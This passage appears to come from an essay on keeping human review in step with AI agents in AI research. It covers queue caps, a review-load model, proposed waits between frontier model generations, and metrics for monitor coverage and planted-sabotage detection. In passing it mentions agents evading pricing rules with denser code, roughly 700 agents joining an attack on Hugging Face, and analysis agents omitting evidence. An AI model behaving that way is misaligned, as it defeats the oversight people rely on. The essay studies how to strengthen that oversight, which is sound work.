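In a 2025 paper on co-improvement, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, rather than try to remove people from AI research. The systems would help with every stage, from choosing a problem to running the experiments. Developers would create benchmarks and training data for collaboration, as they already have for programming. Weston and Foerster argue that fully autonomous self-improvement is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. They expect collaboration to be faster and safer, and to make people better researchers.

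In terms of the earlier formula, they want to increase the amount of useful human judgment instead of waiting for AI to replace it. That would help most if σ is low. If σ is high, a company that leaves people out might move faster, and safety would be the main reason for partnership.

Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI is closer to the proposed partnership between humans and agents than to full automation, but this may only be because today's agents can't work alone. It doesn't show that a company would choose partnership once they could.

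Partnership also takes time, which people are short of. Researchers who run sixteen agents at once have enough time to approve the agents' plans, but hardly enough to develop the plans with them. Co-improvement would probably mean working closely with a few agents to choose the problem and design the check, while other agents do the work that the check can score.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such a partnership produces better research than agents alone at the same cost. METR's pilot could test this with an added group of agents that work without people. The timed task would be easiest to start with, but questions like those set by Kirgis and colleagues would test Weston and Foerster's proposal more fairly, because most of the difficulty is in choosing what to try next.

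## Should improvement wait for human review?

A developer can limit its agents' output to what people can review, instead of looking for more human judgments. A team can do this on its own, and probably should for changes that are hard to undo. Whether a company or a whole industry should wait is less clear, because it depends on whether competitors wait too and on what reviewers could learn in the meantime.

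### Limits a team can set

In the first example, the team's agents produce 100 changes a day that need a verdict, but its three reviewers can examine only 54. The team could cap the list of unreviewed changes at 54, so that once it's full, an agent can't add a change until a reviewer has dealt with an old one. If reviewers take the oldest change first, no change waits longer than about a day, because the longest wait is the number of changes on the list divided by the number the reviewers examine per day.

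The cap stops the backlog from growing, but it lets the agents submit only 54 changes a day instead of 100. They can use the spare time for work that doesn't need human review, such as speeding up code, where a timer can measure the result, or for writing tests that make their changes easier to review. Limiting the number of agents has a similar effect, and in the queueing example a small cut made waits much shorter. But it is a cruder limit, because a faster model can produce more changes with the same number of agents.

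With checkpoints, agents work freely for a round, then stop until people have judged the result. Long rounds save votes, because one large gain takes far fewer votes to confirm than ten small ones, but they also accumulate more faults. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a round of ten changes has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a round of fifty has a 64% chance.

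If a checkpoint fails, people don't have to discard the whole round. When one of ten changes did obvious damage, they can compare the version from halfway through with the original to see which half contains the faulty change, then repeat the process within that half. They will find the change in at most four comparisons. Keeping the other changes is harder if the agents built later ones on the faulty one.

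### Why hiring may not be enough

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a general argument for limiting what reaches reviewers. The paper is about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI has made it cheap to submit more and longer documents. Proper review is possible only if

number of submissions × review time per submission ≤ reviewers' available time

Naito assumes that the left side, the load, grows by a percentage g each year, while hiring adds the same number of reviewers each year. If reviewers start with s times as much time as they need, and hiring adds a fraction a of the original staff each year, they become overloaded after t years, where

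(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Suppose an office starts with twice the staff time it needs, adds 10% of its original staff each year, and has a load that grows by 30% a year. It becomes overloaded after 3.9 years. Doubling both the initial staff and the yearly hires would extend that to 7.4 years, while halving the load's growth rate to 15% would extend it to 9.9 years. If the office adds the same number of people each year, a compounding load will eventually exceed its capacity, however large that number is.

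AI companies would have far less time. Agent hours per researcher at OpenAI grew elevenfold in five months, or doubled about every six weeks. If the review load grew as fast, doubling the number of reviewers would cover six weeks of growth. The load has probably grown more slowly, because many agent hours need no human judgment.

Hiring doesn't have to be linear, though. Anthropic roughly tripled its staff in a year, and a growing company can keep hiring in proportion to its size for a while. In that case, Naito's argument holds only if the load grows by a larger percentage than the staff. Naito also assumes that AI assistance can help only by a limited amount, since people have to verify the AI reviewer too. That may be too pessimistic where an AI evaluator works well, because the number of human labels needed to check it doesn't grow with the number of outputs it scores.

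### Putting a price on reviewers' time

Naito proposes a three-part scheme that makes submissions costlier the more review time they are likely to need, without anyone judging their quality.

1. A score estimates the work from things a computer can count. For a patent application these might be claims, pages and references, each divided by the usual number. Suppose an application has three times the usual number of claims, twice the usual pages and half the usual references. With equal weights its score is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Anything below the usual number counts as 1, so a short reference list can't offset a long text.
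2. A cap limits the total time reviewers spend, for example to 100 hours a week. They carry unfinished work over to the next week.
3. Submissions with a high score, or from someone who has used up their allowance, cost the submitter extra. In Naito's version a verified person has to spend time waiting for each one. Money wouldn't work as well, because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people.

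The cap protects reviewers even if the score is badly wrong, since a harder submission uses more of the 100 hours. The cap doesn't limit the backlog, though. If demand starts at the cap and grows by 30% a year, reviewers can accept only about 7% of it after ten years, and the office has to decide openly what to turn away or delay.

Some evidence from patent offices supports the approach. Naito cites research in which examiners given less time per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones. Prices also change behaviour, but not always as intended. When the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Agents would probably be very good at this kind of evasion. If a company charged for lines of code, an agent could write fewer, denser lines that take just as long to review.

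The rest of the argument is theoretical. Nobody has tested the combined score against real review times, and Naito's simulation uses assumed ranges for its inputs. In that simulation, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but this advantage disappeared in most simulated cases if the effect wore off within about six years.

The design also assumes that anyone can submit work, whereas an AI company controls its own agents and can run fewer of them. Agents lose nothing by waiting, so a required wait would have no effect unless an employee had to do the waiting. But research teams inside a company compete for the same reviewers, so the company could give each team a weekly allowance of reviewer minutes. A team with 600 minutes would then have to choose between one enormous change and thirty ordinary ones. The company could also use Naito's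 method for setting the cap, which is to record how reviewers' error rates change with their workload, set the limit below the point where errors start to rise, and check it with planted faults.

### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an industry-wide limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that US law require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

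Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule. This makes sense, but the boundary will be hard to draw, because a better tool for finding faults in training data could serve both safety research and the work the rule is meant to delay.

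The wait would usually delay progress by less than its full length, because people and older models could keep working. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of T days costs

delay = T × (1 − 1/s)

With the 1.8-fold speedup that METR's pilot found between two Claude models, a 90-day wait would delay work by 40 days and a 14-day wait by six. If the new model were ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay work by 81 days. So the rule causes little delay while models improve gradually and much more after a big jump, when people probably need the time most. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would also limit the chain to about four generations a year.

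The word "significantly" leaves a loophole. A developer could make several smaller improvements, each just below the threshold, and never have to wait. A regulator would need to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, so that small gains count together toward the threshold.

### Would competitors wait too?

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself, and that the tools for pacing the whole industry don't exist yet. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed at first, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives a later count of over 1,350. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, so people can sign it even if they disagree about whether to use that ability.

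According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each 90-day wait delayed US companies by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. This is close to a worst case, since the delay is normally shorter than the wait. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in pushing beyond the frontier rather than catching up with it.

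Governments have shown little interest so far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and China called it a "Cold War playbook". Rival companies have been more receptive. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the call, and OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei wants governments to help them coordinate.

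Even a law would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see what a company is using each model for. Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this, but thezvi writes that the access is narrower than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. To check a waiting period, evaluators would at least need records of every job the new model ran, including jobs on servers the company might not want to disclose.

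Other critics suspect that the rules would serve Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that they would give power to auditors with financial and personal ties to the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers, and that Amodei says nothing about who controls the regulator. The suspicion is reasonable for the audits and licences but less convincing for the wait itself, which would mainly slow whoever has the most capable model. Depending on how the law defined the frontier, the wait might not apply to a company that was catching up until it passed the leader.

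Other critics consider the wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 90 days would add about a year and a half. The longer total is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, but only if each wait delays development by its full length. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Someone who thinks the next few generations could be catastrophic has little reason to settle for slowing development.

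### What could reviewers learn in 90 days?

One person who compares answers for six hours a day, at two minutes per comparison, can cast 1,800 votes in a 14-day wait, enough to confirm a difference of about 23 rating points. In a 90-day wait, the same person can cast about 11,500 votes, enough to confirm a difference of about 9 points. But seven people could collect as many votes in 14 days as one person could in 90, so a company that only wants more votes can hire more voters instead of waiting longer.

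Waiting is most useful when reviewers need information that takes time to appear. Users may need weeks to notice that an assistant has made them worse at their jobs, and a fault in a long-running project may appear only near the end. Researchers who find a new kind of misbehaviour also need time to invent a test for it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests what skilled outsiders can find out in that time. It ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which is in the middle of Amodei's range, although METR studied how fast research was going, not whether a particular model was safe. Even with internal data and interviews, METR could estimate the speed-up only within a wide range. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another 78 days might have narrowed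 the estimate, but some of the uncertainty seems to come from the evidence itself.

Access to data can matter more to reviewers than extra time. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by Redwood Research and METR into an incident in which about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, far too many to read closely, so they used AI agents to help analyse them. Those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigators could have missed those findings even after months more work on the original data.

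Anthropic's own delay has had a more tangible result. The company moved people to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving them probably mattered as much as the delay, and the figure doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic would have found anyway.

A fixed wait also gives a company little reason to look hard for problems, because it ends on the same day whatever reviewers find. Amodei has suggested checkpoints as well, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further. This gives the company a reason to produce the evidence, but also to argue for easy tests. Before the wait begins, reviewers should therefore write down which tests they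 will run and which results would extend it.

### Which measurements would reveal a widening gap?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research AI does, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the first figures. Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and has had some part in over 90% of it. In one week of July, safety work used 6% of the computing power for research and development.

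The oversight figures cover more than 30,000 agents running at the same time. Of more than a billion decisions, automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000. A slower system examines some of the records afterwards and flags one or two cases per thousand. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reach people. If each takes an hour, two people could review them all.

Anthropic's staff can probably keep up with the cases they receive, but the figure doesn't show whether they receive the right ones. If the number of agents doubled and people still got 50 cases a week, the agents might be behaving better, the monitors might be missing more, or somebody might have raised the threshold because the staff were busy. To tell which, people would have to check a random sample of the activity the monitors let through.

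Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a broader set of 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026). They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This concept is broader than the human-input gap because it also counts oversight by AI tools. They also separate the *ability* to oversee from the oversight that happens, since a company with plenty of reviewers may still skip reviews to save time.

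The table compares the main measurements from both proposals.

| Measurement | Would it reveal a widening gap? |
|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | No, it counts activity |
| Number of researchers; division of computing power | No, though fewer researchers could mean less review |
| Cases passed to people | Not without a check on what the monitors miss |
| Share of agent activity monitored, and delay before detection | Partly, if coverage falls or delays grow |
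| Actions that agents may take without approval | Partly, since a longer list means more need for oversight |
| Researchers' time spent on oversight | Only in comparison with the amount of work to review |
| Share of deliberate sabotage caught in tests | Yes, if the ability to catch it falls |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Yes, most directly |

The last measurement tracks AI-generated work after its release. Suppose 2% of closely reviewed changes and 3% of briefly reviewed ones proved defective last quarter, and this quarter the figures are 2% and 7%. Brief reviews are no longer good enough, even though the number of reviews hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than the other oversight metrics they recommend to companies, because somebody has to label every change and track what happens to it.

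The comparison can mislead if teams send their riskiest changes for close review, since those changes would have more defects anyway. A company could avoid this by choosing some routine changes at random for close review. It would still learn about some defects only months later, so it should also run the sabotage tests, which produce results within days. If reviewers and monitors start to catch less of the planted sabotage, the company can lower its cap on unreviewed work before the real defects appear.
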